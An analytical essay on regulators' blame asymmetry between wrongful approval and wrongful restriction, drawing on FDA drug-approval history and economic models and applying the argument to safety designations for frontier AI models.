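# Regulator blame and the unseen costs of restricting AI models

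## Two kinds of regulatory error and who is blamed for each

Under approval regulation, a maker must test a product before selling it, and the regulator can veto the sale based on the results. Medicines are the standard example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has checked new drugs for safety since 1938 and also for effectiveness since 1962. Such a regulator can err by approving a harmful product or by holding back a useful one. Critics have argued for decades that FDA officials fear the first error far more than the second, because the public blames them for the first and hardly notices the second, and that patients die because of the resulting caution. Some people now expect regulators of advanced AI to behave the same way, and by 2026 the debate included calls for an "FDA for AI".

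### The insulin application of 1982

In May 1982 the drug company Eli Lilly asked the FDA to approve human insulin made in genetically engineered bacteria. Diabetics then injected insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cows, and a falling supply of pancreases had raised fears of a shortage. Henry Miller, the physician who led the FDA's review team, found the case fairly easy because Lilly had tried the product on thousands of diabetics and the agency knew insulins well. After four months the team was ready to recommend approval, when the average new drug took 30.5 months.

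Miller's supervisor would not sign. According to Miller's 2000 article for the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, the supervisor agreed that the data showed the drug was safe and effective but objected to approving it so quickly. "Think how bad it will look", he argued, if a drug the agency had passed so fast later did some harm. About a month later, the supervisor went on vacation, and Miller took the file to the supervisor's boss, who signed. The drug was approved in October.

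The supervisor, whom Miller does not name, might have told it differently. In April 1982 the FDA had approved another Lilly product, the arthritis drug Oraflex. On August 4 Lilly pulled it from the market after reports of severe liver damage in patients, according to the Federal Register's *Eli Lilly and Co.; Withdrawal of Approval of a New Drug Application* (2013). The withdrawal came less than four months after the approval and only weeks before Miller's team finished. Miller does not mention Oraflex, and any link to the insulin refusal is conjecture. Still, an official in that position in September had recent reason to think that good trial data do not settle what happens once a drug is in wide use.

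The waiting patients still had treatment, because animal insulin stayed on sale. In *'Human' insulin versus animal insulin in people with diabetes mellitus*, Richter and Neises (2005) reviewed the trials and found no clinically relevant differences between the two kinds, though no high-quality trial had examined mortality or the complications of diabetes. A few weeks' delay probably did very little harm, except perhaps to the few people who reacted badly to animal insulin.

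Miller retold the anecdote some two decades later for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and this time had the supervisor say "people will say we rushed it, and we'll be toast". Neither version is a transcript, but in both the supervisor's motive was fear of blame rather than doubts about the drug. The anecdote is still limited evidence, because it is one official's memory of another and the application was approved in five months anyway, which Miller himself calls an anomalous speed.

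### Names for the errors

Wrongful approval means allowing a drug or AI model that does more harm than good. Wrongful restriction means refusing, delaying, limiting or recalling one that would have done more good than harm. The supervisor was trying to avoid any chance of a wrongful approval. If Miller was right about the drug, the supervisor was committing a small wrongful restriction.

Both definitions depend on the net effect, which officials cannot always know when they decide. Miller's example of a bad approval is the swine flu vaccine of 1976. It worked against the virus, but it left a small number of people with temporary paralysis, and the epidemic it was meant for never came. If the epidemic had come, the same vaccine might well have counted as a success. An official can weigh the evidence properly and still make either error. He can also be blamed without having made an error, since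 the paralysis would have made the news whether or not the epidemic came.

Much of the literature uses "Type I" and "Type II" for these mistakes, and the labels cause trouble. Miller and most other critics of the FDA call wrongful approval Type I. Yet the subtitle of an article that he wrote with a former White House and congressional lawyer, Cohrssen and Miller (2016), in *The FDA's Dr. Nos*, blames the agency's "fear of Type II errors", while the text underneath has the agency dreading Type I errors and committing Type II errors to avoid them. (An editor may have written the subtitle.)

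The slip is easy to make because neither label is tied to a particular kind of harm. In statistics, a Type I error is a false alarm, in which the tester rejects a starting assumption (the null hypothesis) that is true. A drug trial usually starts from the assumption that the drug does nothing, so a false alarm means crediting a useless drug, which pushes toward approval. A test for a dangerous ability in an AI model would normally start from the assumption that the model lacks the ability, so a false alarm means seeing a danger that does not exist, which pushes toward restriction.

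"False positive" and "false negative" also swap meanings. *The Invisible Graveyard*, Pandolfi's online essay about the FDA, calls wrongful approval a false positive, which makes sense if the positive finding is that a drug works. In AI testing, the positive finding is that a model can do something dangerous, so wrongful approval is a false negative.

| | Drug trial | AI capability test |
|---|---|---|
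| A positive result means | the drug works | the model has the dangerous capability |
| A false positive leads toward | wrongful approval | wrongful restriction |
| A false negative leads toward | wrongful restriction | wrongful approval |

The phrase "leads toward" is deliberate, because a restriction can be wrongful even when the test behind it was accurate. If a model has a dangerous capability but does far more good than harm, withholding it from use would be a wrongful restriction.

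### The argument from blame

Critics of the FDA argue that the victims of a harmful drug are easier to identify than the victims of a delayed one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, an essay on a website devoted to criticism of the agency, describes a hypothetical boy named Tommy, from Saginaw, Michigan, who is gravely ill from a new drug's side effects. Reporters film him in the hospital and interview his parents when he dies, and the blame falls on the company and on the officials who approved the drug. If Tommy instead dies of a disease that a drug still under review would have cured, his parents and doctors will probably never hear of the drug. He is then a statistical victim, meaning that a researcher might estimate how many such deaths the delay caused, but nobody can show that his was one of them.

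The next premise is that officials respond to this difference. According to the same essay, FDA reviewers are immune from suits for negligence, so the threats they face are congressional hearings, television exposés and damaged careers. Secure civil service jobs ought to reduce their fear of these, but Miller complains that they do not.

Alexander Schmidt, whom President Nixon appointed to run the FDA in 1973, gave the best-known testimony on this point. He said in 1974 that he could not find a single instance in the agency's history of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a new drug, while hearings to criticize approvals had been "so frequent that we aren't able to count them". He added that the message to his staff could not be clearer. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, a polemic from around 1990, takes the remark from a 1983 book by the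 economists Henry Grabowski and John Vernon, and other critics have repeated it since.

Schmidt had good reason to resent congressional hearings. A biographical note from the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library describes an agency in turmoil when he arrived, with a group of its own employees complaining to Congress and hearings that occupied Schmidt and several of his deputies at once. But he was making a factual claim about what Congress had investigated, which an opponent could have refuted with one counterexample. The claim is about the pressure on reviewers and doesn't show how far they gave in to it. By 1980 it was also out of date, because the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report that year on how the FDA's slowness held up important drugs.

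If the premises hold, the regulator faces a blame asymmetry, meaning it suffers more for a wrongful approval than for a wrongful restriction that does society as much harm. The comparison requires equal harm because if one mistake kills ten times as many people as the other, heavier blame for the deadlier one is not a distortion.

The critics conclude from the asymmetry that officials delay too much, which is the largest inference in their argument. Pressure toward caution pushes officials toward delay, but they may not end up too cautious, because drug companies and patients push the other way and the law might have required too little caution to begin with. Showing that officials delay too much requires some independent idea of how much delay is right.

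Critics have a second argument for worrying more about restriction, one that doesn't depend on blame. When a bad drug reaches the market, patients fall ill, doctors report it and the maker withdraws it, as Lilly did with Oraflex. A good drug that never reaches the market produces no such signal, so even a regulator with no career to protect would learn more from wrongly approving a drug than from wrongly keeping one off the market. This argument is strong for drugs, but it depends on the damage from a bad approval staying small enough to stop and repair.

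Some cases break the pattern but tend to support the mechanism, because officials acted when the victims of delay were identifiable. People with AIDS in the 1980s knew which drugs they were waiting for and who was holding them up, and in October 1988 activists demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters. The agency eased access to experimental drugs in several ways, and it had already approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in a record 107 days. Cohrssen and Miller tell a similar, more personal story about Richard Pazdur, head of the FDA's cancer drug office, who had a reputation for obstruction until his wife developed ovarian cancer in 2012. Approval times for cancer drugs then dropped. But Congress also gave the FDA a new fast track for promising drugs that year, so his change of heart may explain only part of the drop.

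Regulators also get credit unevenly. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey withheld approval of the sedative thalidomide from 1960 while she looked into reports of nerve damage, and she won a presidential medal for it. But people saw her caution as heroic only because other countries had sold the drug and thousands of children there were born with severe defects. Without that comparison, they might have seen her as just another official delaying a drug.

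### The "invisible graveyard"

Critics use the phrase "invisible graveyard" for the people who die because a useful product was withheld and whom nobody can individually identify. *Studied to Death* (Flatten 2018), a report for the free-market Goldwater Institute, credits the phrase to unnamed "critics of the current system", but Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, had used it by 2015. In *A Deadly Caution*, published that year by the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), he wrote that newspapers tell the stories of people killed by a bad drug, whereas after a wrongful refusal "the bodies are buried in an invisible graveyard". The article reprints a post from his blog, which a footnote in a Mercatus Center publication dates to the day before, August 26, 2015. Tabarrok cites nobody for the phrase and may have coined it. *Deadly Overcaution* had earlier described the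 victims of delay as "invisible" to politicians and the press, and had put their number in the thousands for single drugs.

Nearly everyone in this literature writes for a free-market institute, and some want to abolish the FDA's veto and leave it only to certify drugs or inform patients. They may still be right, but their affiliations and policy goals are a reason to want better evidence than their anecdotes.

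### Capability decisions about AI models

The AI counterpart of a drug approval starts with tests on a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Testers check, for instance, whether the model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. They ask it expert questions, give it practice tasks, or compare how well people do with and without its help. Someone must then judge whether the results cross a threshold set in advance.

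A designation is a decision to treat the model as having the dangerous capability, and it triggers restrictions. These may be filters on the model's answers, limits on who can use it, or tighter security against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. In the extreme case, the developer does not release the model. In 2025, American developers mostly made these decisions themselves, under policies they had written, but in 2026 the US government also made some.

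On May 22, 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Its policy required them once a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed that threshold. It had clearly ruled this out for every previous model but could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. They consisted of filters that check conversations in real time for a narrow range of weapons-related material, and more than 100 security controls, many of them meant to prevent theft of the model's weights.

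Strictly speaking, then, nobody had a positive test result, true or false. The restriction rested on the burden of proof. American drug law made a similar change in 1962, when it began requiring the FDA to affirmatively find that a drug was safe and effective. Before that, an application went through automatically unless the agency denied it. Under such a rule, doubt alone is enough to justify a restriction, and doubt is likely to grow as models get better at the tests.

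It is hard to tell from outside whether the restriction was wrongful, because a biologist who gets a refusal instead of a useful answer does not make the news. The FDA's critics describe the same problem. But the stakes for the decision-maker were different from those in Miller's office. Anthropic put the model on sale the same day, so the restriction was only partial, and a company that filters too much annoys its customers and loses money. A government official who made the same decision would be blamed if a model helped with an attack, but would face almost no consequences for the refused answers.

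The drug critics' reasoning suggests that officials in that position would designate models as dangerous more often than a fair weighing of harms and benefits would justify, if its premises are true and carry over to AI. Whether such caution would still be a mistake once unlikely but catastrophic outcomes are counted is a separate question. The FDA's critics assume that faster approvals would cause perhaps hundreds of extra deaths but save thousands of lives, and that bad approvals would be discovered and corrected. Both assumptions could fail in a pandemic that someone started with a model's help.

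## Formal models of a regulator who fears blame

A short formula expresses the critics' reasoning about the FDA and gives a rough estimate of how large the effect of blame could be. Political scientists and economists have also built more detailed models of officials who worry about their reputations. Some of these models support the critics, but others predict that the same worry will make a regulator too lenient.

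### The approval threshold

Suppose a regulator must either release a product or restrict it, without knowing whether it is harmful. Let p be the probability that it is. If the product is harmful, releasing it costs society H. If it is not, restricting it costs society the benefit B that people would have had from it. The expected cost of release is then pH, and the expected cost of restriction is (1 − p)B. Society should prefer release whenever the first is smaller than the second, which works out to:

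p < B / (B + H)

If B and H are both 1,000 lives, society should accept any product with less than a 50% chance of being harmful, because the potential benefit and harm are equal. If H were 10,000 lives, the threshold would drop to about 9%.

Now suppose the regulator cares only about blame. Let a be the share of the harm that it feels, and b the share of the lost benefit. It releases the product when:

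p < bB / (bB + aH)

If the regulator feels all of the harm (a = 1) but only a tenth of the lost benefit (b = 0.1), the threshold is 100 / (100 + 1,000), or about 9%. The regulator then behaves as society would want it to if the product could kill ten times as many people as it really can.

| Share of harm felt (a) | Share of lost benefit felt (b) | Highest acceptable chance of harm when B = H |
|---|---|---|
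| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.1 | about 9% |
| 0.1 | 1 | about 91% |

Only the ratio of a to b matters. A regulator that feels a tenth of everything makes the same choices as one that feels all of it, so indifference to the public does not by itself make an agency too cautious. (It might make the agency lazy, but that's a different complaint.)

A blame asymmetry changes only some decisions. In the example, the regulator and society agree on products with less than a 9% chance of being harmful and on those with more than a 50% chance, but disagree on those in between. The regulator would refuse a product with a 30% chance of harm, even though on average it would save 700 lives and cause 300 deaths, a net gain of 400 lives.

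Most officials presumably care about the public as well as about blame. For an official who weights the two equally, a death from a bad release counts as 2 and a death from a wrongful restriction as 1.1. His threshold then rises back to about 35%, which reduces the bias but does not remove it. The formula also assumes that blame grows in proportion to harm, so a cap on the regulator's penalty would change the result for the largest disasters.

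### Waiting for more evidence

Drug regulators can also wait. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter modeled approval as an optimal stopping problem, in which the agency must decide when to stop gathering information and act. The harm it observes in a drug's trials is the drug's true danger plus random noise, and its estimate of that danger grows more precise with time. When it approves the drug, the agency benefits politically from the people who wanted it, but any harm the drug later does damages the agency's reputation.

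Carpenter assumes that the agency can't get this reputation back. It could recall a bad drug, but by then observers would have concluded that it had made a bad decision, so he calls approval "reputationally irreversible".

If the agency knew a drug's danger exactly, it would approve any drug whose harm to its reputation was smaller than the benefit of approving it. Because it doesn't know, it waits until the estimated danger falls below the break-even level by some margin. This margin reflects how much the agency could still learn by waiting, and it shrinks as evidence comes in. Very quick approvals are therefore rare, even for good drugs. Some drugs are never approved, though the agency in the model cannot reject any. The real FDA was similar when Carpenter wrote, because it declared a drug "not approvable" and let the company come back with more data. A drug that is safe enough by the agency's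 own standard is eventually approved, so wrongful restriction in this model takes the form of delay.

Some of that delay is sensible. In the earlier example, the product has a 30% chance of being harmful, and 1,000 lives are at stake either way. Suppose another year of trials would show whether it is harmful but lose a tenth of the benefit. If nobody can reverse a bad approval, approving now saves an expected 400 lives and waiting saves 630, so even a regulator who doesn't fear blame should wait.

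But Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that regulators can pull drugs from the market, which makes approval reversible "at least in fact". Suppose a recall would stop the damage after 100 deaths instead of 1,000. Approving now would then save an expected 670 lives, compared with 630 for waiting, so society should not wait. An agency that would take the full blame despite the recall still counts only 400 for approving now, so it waits. This is one way a blame asymmetry can arise, since the recall cuts the harm by nine tenths without reducing the blame.

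In Carpenter's model, a higher political payoff from approving a drug leads the regulator to approve it faster. The payoff rises with the number of patients and with the number of people who will lobby for each of them. His example is the AIDS drug ddI, which the FDA approved quickly amid protests. The payoff falls once other drugs for the disease are on sale, because patients who already have a treatment mostly stop pressing the agency. The model doesn't require the payoff to equal the drug's value to society, so a well-organized group of patients could push the agency into approving a drug too early, while scattered patients with an equally bad disease could wait too long.

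The agency also needs less evidence from a company that has already submitted many drugs, because it is less uncertain about that company. Up to a point, this holds even if the company's safety record is worse than average. Carpenter mainly wanted to show that an agency could favor big, established companies without having been captured by them. By that logic, the FDA should have approved Lilly's insulin quickly. The supervisor's worry about haste, as Miller reports it, is a cruder fear than the one in the model.

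### When the company knows more than the regulator

Carpenter's model takes the flow of applications as given, but real companies choose what to submit with the regulator's likely answer in mind. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), Carpenter and Ting model a company that starts out knowing more about its product than the regulator does. They report that of about 16,700 drugs that had reached human testing and had reliable records, companies had submitted only about 2,800 to the FDA.

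The company can run up to two trials, whose results everyone sees. At each step it may submit the product, test it again or give up, and every trial costs money. The company and the regulator both want good products on the market, but the regulator has a higher standard. By assumption, a strong product meets that standard after one successful trial and a weak product needs two successes. The regulator can't see whether a product is strong or weak.

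If the regulator approved every product with one success, companies would rush to submit weak products, but if it refused them all, it would lose strong ones. Often its best policy is to refuse an unpredictable fraction of applications, just large enough that a company gains nothing by submitting a weak product. It therefore approves some weak products and refuses some strong ones. It would make neither error if it knew what the company knew and could run trials itself. So the FDA's refusal of a good drug is weak evidence that officials feared blame, because a regulator with no fear of blame but the same lack of information would also refuse some good drugs.

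The regulator makes different errors with small and large companies, depending on how long they have tested their products. Trials are relatively cheap for large, experienced companies. After short testing, the regulator has more reason to suspect a small company, which may be submitting a weak product early to avoid paying for another trial. It therefore refuses more of the small companies' products, including good ones, and approves more of the large companies' bad ones. After long testing, it has more reason to suspect a large company, which can afford to keep testing a doubtful drug, whereas a small company that has paid for an expensive second trial probably believes in its product. The regulator then wrongly refuses more products from large companies and wrongly approves more from small ones.

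Carpenter and Ting tested the predictions about wrongful approvals on two sets of drugs. For 196 drugs that the FDA approved between 1976 and 1985, they used a count of the lines of significant revisions the agency later made to each label. Half the drugs had such revisions. For 1,071 mostly later drugs, they checked whether any other highly developed country had taken the drug off its market, and 6.1% of the drugs met this test. They measured a company's size by how many experimental drugs it had previously developed.

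The data best fit the less obvious prediction. Among large companies with long testing times, those with more experience had fewer bad approvals in both data sets. In the second set, an increase of one standard deviation in experience was associated with a drop of 9 percentage points in withdrawals abroad, nearly the entire rate for that sample. The prediction for short testing times had weaker support. In the published results, it was statistically significant only in a group of 18 drugs.

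They also looked at what happened after 1992, when companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. Shorter reviews were associated with fewer bad approvals, if anything, but the association was statistically significant only when they defined a bad approval as a drug that never reached at least five other rich countries. They acknowledge that better ways of spotting hazards before approval could explain this. Companies may also have kept drugs out of those countries for business reasons.

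Carpenter and Ting's work has two limits that matter for the argument about blame. First, they judge errors by the regulator's own standard. If fear of blame had pushed that standard far too high, refusing a drug that society needed would not count as an error, so the model cannot show whether the FDA is too cautious. Second, their tests leave out wrongful refusals. The FDA eventually approves most drugs that sell abroad, which leaves very few cases to study. Nobody can tell which drugs every country wrongly refused, so researchers, like newspapers, have trouble identifying the people harmed.

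### Officials who avoid complaints

The threshold formula takes a blame asymmetry as given. In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2009), the Oxford economist Clare Leaver derived one from the way mistakes become public. The officials in her model want to make good decisions, but they also want colleagues and future employers to think they are capable, so they end up choosing whatever produces the least "squawk".

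Her example is a regulator of electricity prices. The regulator can be tough and cut the company's prices, or be generous and leave them alone. Cutting prices is right if the company's costs have fallen, and leaving them alone is right if costs haven't fallen. The company knows its true costs. It lets everyone know that it will publicize a tough decision that turns out to be wrong and keep quiet about a generous one.

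For illustration, suppose half of all officials are able and read the company's costs correctly 90% of the time, while the rest are right 60% of the time. If onlookers assume that every official acts on her own reading, they learn nothing about her ability from a generous decision and still put the chance that she is able at 50%. A tough decision raises that chance to 60% if it proves right and lowers it to 20% if it proves wrong. After a tough decision, the chance averages 44% for a weak official and 56% for an able one. Being generous is therefore better for a weak official's reputation, while an able official can expect to gain from being tough.

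Weak officials who care enough about their reputation will therefore sometimes be generous against their own judgment. They won't always do this, because then any tough decision would mark an official as able, and weak officials would want to make tough decisions too.

The bias reverses if only generous mistakes become public, making weak officials too tough. It disappears if the public learns about all mistakes, since officials then cannot hide any of them, or if it learns about none.

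Drug approval resembles the version of the model that is biased toward toughness, because wrongful approvals come to light more often than wrongful refusals, which makes refusing safer for the reviewer. If Leaver's reasoning applies here, the excess caution should come mostly from reviewers who doubt their own judgment, and it should shrink if someone regularly checked how refused drugs fared in other countries and published the results.

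Leaver looked for such behavior in the American state commissions that regulate electricity prices. Commissioners serve fixed terms, and she reasoned that those with short terms worry more about what future employers think. Commissions with longer terms should therefore be braver and hold more reviews of a company's rates when its costs are falling, since such a review would probably lower its prices. The rival theory of "capture", in which companies win over their regulators, predicts fewer reviews under long terms, because the two sides have more time to form close ties.

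Data on 99 electric companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990 supported Leaver's theory. Her 2007 working paper reports that lengthening regulators' terms from five to six years was associated with a rise of about 6 percentage points in the yearly chance of a review. The rise was about 12 points where costs had fallen most, and there was no rise where costs had grown most. Household electricity prices were also lower by 0.067 cents per kilowatt-hour for each extra year of term.

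Leaver put that saving at about $20 per household a year, but the figure looks too high because it assumes that a household used 105 million BTU of electricity, or about 31,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly three times what a typical American home uses. About $7 is more plausible. The records also often didn't show whether the company or the commission had started a review. Only five of the states changed their terms during the period, so most of the comparison is between states that may have differed in other ways. Still, several statistical methods gave the same result, and reviews became less common in states that shortened their terms.

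The study is some of the better evidence that officials avoid decisions that get them criticized. But in this case officials were lenient, because the companies were the ones who would complain, and households paid for it.

### Agencies that hear from only some of those they wrong

In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003), the economist Canice Prendergast reached a similar result by examining how superiors supervise officials. Superiors can't check every case, so they mostly wait for complaints. Prendergast observes that this works badly when the agency hands out something that people want whether or not they should have it. People who are wrongly turned down will complain, but people who wrongly get the benefit, such as guilty suspects whom the police let go, keep quiet.

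Suppose an official who is right in 80% of cases believes that she should turn an applicant down. If she does, there is a 20% chance that she is wrong, in which case the applicant complains and her superiors investigate and penalize her. If she approves the application instead, there is an 80% chance that she is wrong, but nobody complains. When her superiors check one in five of the cases without complaints, her risk of a penalty for approving is 16% (80% × 20%), so she does better to approve than to face the 20% risk from refusing.

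Prendergast shows that a well-run agency may respond in ways that look perverse from outside. It may ignore some valid complaints. If the superiors in the example investigated only three complaints in four, refusing would carry a 15% risk and the official would follow her own judgment. The agency may also check more of the cases that draw no complaint, or take longer over decisions so that officials feel surer before they refuse anyone. In that last response, the agency slows down to keep its officials from being too lenient, which is awkward for the FDA's critics, who treat slowness as a symptom of excess caution.

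In *Consumers and Agency Problems*, Prendergast (2002) argues that complaints improve an agency's decisions when its clients want the same outcome as the agency does, and can make them worse when the two disagree.

Prendergast's main real-world example is the Los Angeles police. In 1998 the department began investigating every complaint against officers, up from between 50% and 70% in earlier years. It fired 55 officers that year, compared with an average of 13 a year before. Narcotics arrests fell by half between 1998 and 2001. In *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective*, an article from the University of Chicago's business school, Prendergast describes officers who would "drive and wave" instead of getting out of the car. The timing fits his theory, but a scandal over the department's anti-gang officers in the same period may also have hurt morale.

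Applied directly to drug approval, Prendergast's model predicts that FDA officials will approve drugs too often, the opposite of what the critics claim. The applicants are drug companies, which will complain if they are wrongly refused but not if they are wrongly approved. The critics can be right only if injured patients and the politicians who take up their cause make more trouble for officials than disappointed companies do.

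### When caution follows and when leniency does

Besides visible victims, the critics' conclusion requires that officials be blamed more for mistaken approvals than for mistaken refusals, and that they care enough about their reputations to act on this asymmetry. The asymmetry is most likely when a recall saves lives but doesn't protect the official's reputation, when nobody reviews refusals, and when the people who lose from a restriction are too scattered to protest or never learn what they missed.

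Drug companies do not fit that last description. A company knows which of its products the regulator has refused and what the refusal cost, and it can pay people to argue about it. AI companies also speak up for their interests. The people a bad product harms can be as hard to identify as the people who die waiting for a good one. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. In a disputed memorandum cited by Carpenter and Ting, an FDA epidemiologist suggested that the drug had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths over about five years. Heart attacks are common, so a family whose relative died of one would usually have had no reason to suspect a painkiller.

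In such a case the shares in the formula could switch places. If the regulator feels a tenth of the harm and all of the lost benefit, and the stakes are equal, it will release anything with less than a 91% chance of being harmful, including products up to about ten times as likely to do harm as good.

The same agency could be both too slow to approve a small company's drug for a disease whose patients are not organized and too quick to approve a large company's drug for a common complaint when the side effects look like ordinary illness.

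## Statistical evidence from drug approval

The models allow for bias in either direction, so only data can show which way the FDA is biased. Researchers have collected such data since the early 1970s, mostly to learn what patients lost because of the 1962 drug law. They have done much less to test whether fear of blame was the reason.

### New drugs before and after 1962

The 1962 law required proof that drugs worked, put clinical trials under FDA supervision, and removed a 180-day limit on the agency's decisions. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman counted the drugs with a new active compound that reached the American market each year. The average was 41.5 from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 from 1963 to 1970.

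He built a simple model of the industry to estimate what would have happened without the law. In the model, companies want a larger number of drugs to sell when doctors write more prescriptions and patients spend more on doctors, and each year they close about two thirds of the gap between the number they want and the number they have. He fitted the model to the years 1948 to 1962, where it accounted for 80% of the variation. With the later figures, it predicted 41 new compounds a year, so he attributed the whole drop to the law.

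Fifteen data points are weak support for that conclusion. Drug introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 in 1962, before the law could have had much effect. The model tracks this decline, but he had fitted it to those same years, and its prediction assumes that the industry was about to recover.

The FDA instead attributed the decline to a worldwide slowdown in innovation, arguing that companies had used up the available science. Comparing the United States with Britain helps test this explanation. Peltzman reports that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new compounds as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. The American flow fell by 54% relative to Britain, compared with 66% relative to what his model predicted. A slowdown that hit both countries equally would have left the ratio unchanged, so it can't explain most of the drop. He thought the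 comparison understated the law's effect, because British companies also sold heavily in America and would have abandoned some drugs that were not worth developing for Britain alone.

Losing 25 drugs a year would do no harm if the drugs were useless, and the main purpose of the law was to keep useless drugs off the market. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had often fooled doctors before 1962, they would have stopped prescribing many of the new drugs after a few years' experience. But new compounds from 1960–62 had the same share of prescriptions in their categories, 8.3%, one year after launch and three years after.

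Peltzman also looked at hospitals, where committees often choose the drugs and should have been harder to fool. A year after launch, the drugs from before the law had 14% of sales outside hospitals but less than 6% in hospitals. By the fourth year the hospital figure had doubled to nearly 12%, so the committees had apparently been slower than ordinary doctors to adopt the drugs, not better at judging them. Peltzman suggested that large institutions might avoid risk because their mistakes affect many patients and get wide publicity, which is also how critics explain the FDA's caution.

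The evidence most favorable to the law came from the American Medical Association's drug handbook. Its reviewers questioned the value of 16 of the 80 new compounds they evaluated from 1960–62, but only 9 of 94 from 1964–70. Peltzman estimated that the money wasted on such drugs fell from $17.3 million to $3.4 million a year. But the benefits from new drugs fell about as steeply, and he concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs might have had a similar effect. Overall, he estimated that the law's net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

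The size of this figure depends on how sensitive buyers were to price. Peltzman's data gave two estimates that differed by a factor of ten, and he took the midpoint. He also assumed that four years of use reveals a drug's true value. But when an illness often clears up by itself, a doctor may never learn whether the drug helped, which is why researchers run controlled trials. An official review of drugs from before the law had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective by 1984. Some of these were combinations of older drugs, which Peltzman mostly left out, but the number is hard to reconcile with the idea that the market removes ineffective drugs on its own.

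The study deals with money wasted on ineffective drugs and leaves safety to a separate work, though people often cite it as if it had counted deaths. Peltzman warned that the method was inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs, which matter most in the argument about blame.

### The drug lag behind Britain

The drug lag is the delay between a drug's availability in one country and its approval in another. In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, the pharmacologist William Wardell (1973) measured it from 1962 to 1971. Britain and the United States had similar standards of medicine, but Britain's regulator left questions of effectiveness largely to doctors. Wardell and his colleague Louis Lasagna published the full counts in 1975.

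| Type of drug | Only in Britain | Only in the US | In both, Britain first | In both, US first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart and circulation | 10 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Respiratory | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stomach and bowel | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Antibacterial and related | 16 | 9 | 16 | 10 |
| Cancer and related | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| All nine types studied | 77 | 21 | 43 | 25 |

When Britain was first, it led by an average of 2.8 years. The lag was severe for heart and lung drugs and almost absent for cancer drugs, though the same law covered both.

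In his 1979 article *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies?*, Wardell attributed part of this to individual officials. The FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973, and approvals increased after the agency changed the management of its heart and kidney division. Wardell also described a reviewer who in 1969 blocked a company's trial of aspirin in people who had survived a heart attack. The National Institutes of Health began a similar trial five years later, and he wrote that if it confirmed the benefit, the delay would prove to have been extremely harmful.

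The trial ended soon after his article appeared and found no reduction in deaths. Other trials later showed that aspirin does help such patients, so the reviewer may still have caused deaths, but nobody could have known this in 1969.

A count of missing drugs doesn't show whether they were any good. For *Regulation and Drug Development*, Wardell and Lasagna asked specialists at British teaching hospitals how their recent patients would fare without certain drugs that American doctors lacked or could not officially use for the same condition. The specialists expected fewer than a third of their angina patients to be unaffected by the loss of beta-blockers, which slow the heart and reduce its workload, and a fifth to have a worse outlook. Wardell and Lasagna call these guesses subjective, and the doctors making them had chosen the drugs themselves.

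Britain also took risks that America avoided. It had to withdraw or restrict a few of its extra drugs, including two that damaged the liver, but Wardell and Lasagna found that these added very little to the total harm from medicines. Most serious reactions came from old, familiar drugs. A worse episode was a rise in asthma deaths in the 1960s, which researchers linked to overuse of inhalers. One theory blamed a high-strength version that no company had tried to sell in the United States, but Wardell and Lasagna answered that it contained an old drug.

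They also say that Britain monitored drugs much more closely after approval. Its better record may therefore reflect both easier entry and better monitoring, and a country that copied only the easier entry might do worse.

### How to count deaths from delay

A death toll from delay is usually the product of three numbers:

deaths from delay = years of delay × deaths per year that full use of the drug would prevent × share of suitable patients who would take it

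A complete account would then subtract any deaths the drug caused. Wardell and Lasagna worked through an early example with nitrazepam, a sleeping pill that is much harder to overdose on than the barbiturates Americans were using. Britain had it from 1965, while the first comparable pill reached America in 1971. Official records listed 1,514 accidental deaths from sedatives and sleeping pills in two sample years, or about 757 a year and roughly 3,700 over five years. Nitrazepam made up a third of sleeping-pill use in New Zealand, where health officials had promoted it, so Wardell and Lasagna judged that a third of the deaths, about 1,200, were preventable.

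The economics website Econlib repeats the estimate, but states that more than 3,700 Americans may have died because the FDA had not cleared nitrazepam. That is the total number of deaths before the reduction to a third, so it applies only if every user would have switched. The site also states that the FDA cleared nitrazepam in 1971, but the FDA approved a related drug, flurazepam, that year, and Wardell was still complaining about the absence of nitrazepam in 1979.

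The best-known estimate concerns beta-blockers. The first one, propranolol, went on sale in the United States about three years later than in Britain, and the FDA did not approve it for angina until 1973. By 1975 other countries had nearly a dozen newer beta-blockers. The FDA cited one of these, practolol, as an example of a dangerous drug that America had been right to avoid. It seriously damaged some patients' eyes and skin, and its maker had stopped promoting it. Wardell replied that practolol, "used optimally" in people who had had heart attacks, would save at least 10,000 American lives a year.

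Later trials of similar drugs can be used to check that number. In a large American trial of propranolol that ended in 1981, 9.8% of heart attack survivors on a placebo died within about two years, compared with 7.2% of those on the drug, a difference of 26 lives per 1,000 patients. At that rate, saving 10,000 lives would mean treating about 385,000 survivors a year, which is a lot but not absurd.

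However, doctors underused the drugs even when they were available. Stephen Soumerai and colleagues reported in 1997 that only 21% of eligible elderly heart attack survivors in New Jersey received a beta-blocker between 1987 and 1992, years after the FDA had approved the use. At that rate, the estimate of 10,000 lives would fall to 2,100.

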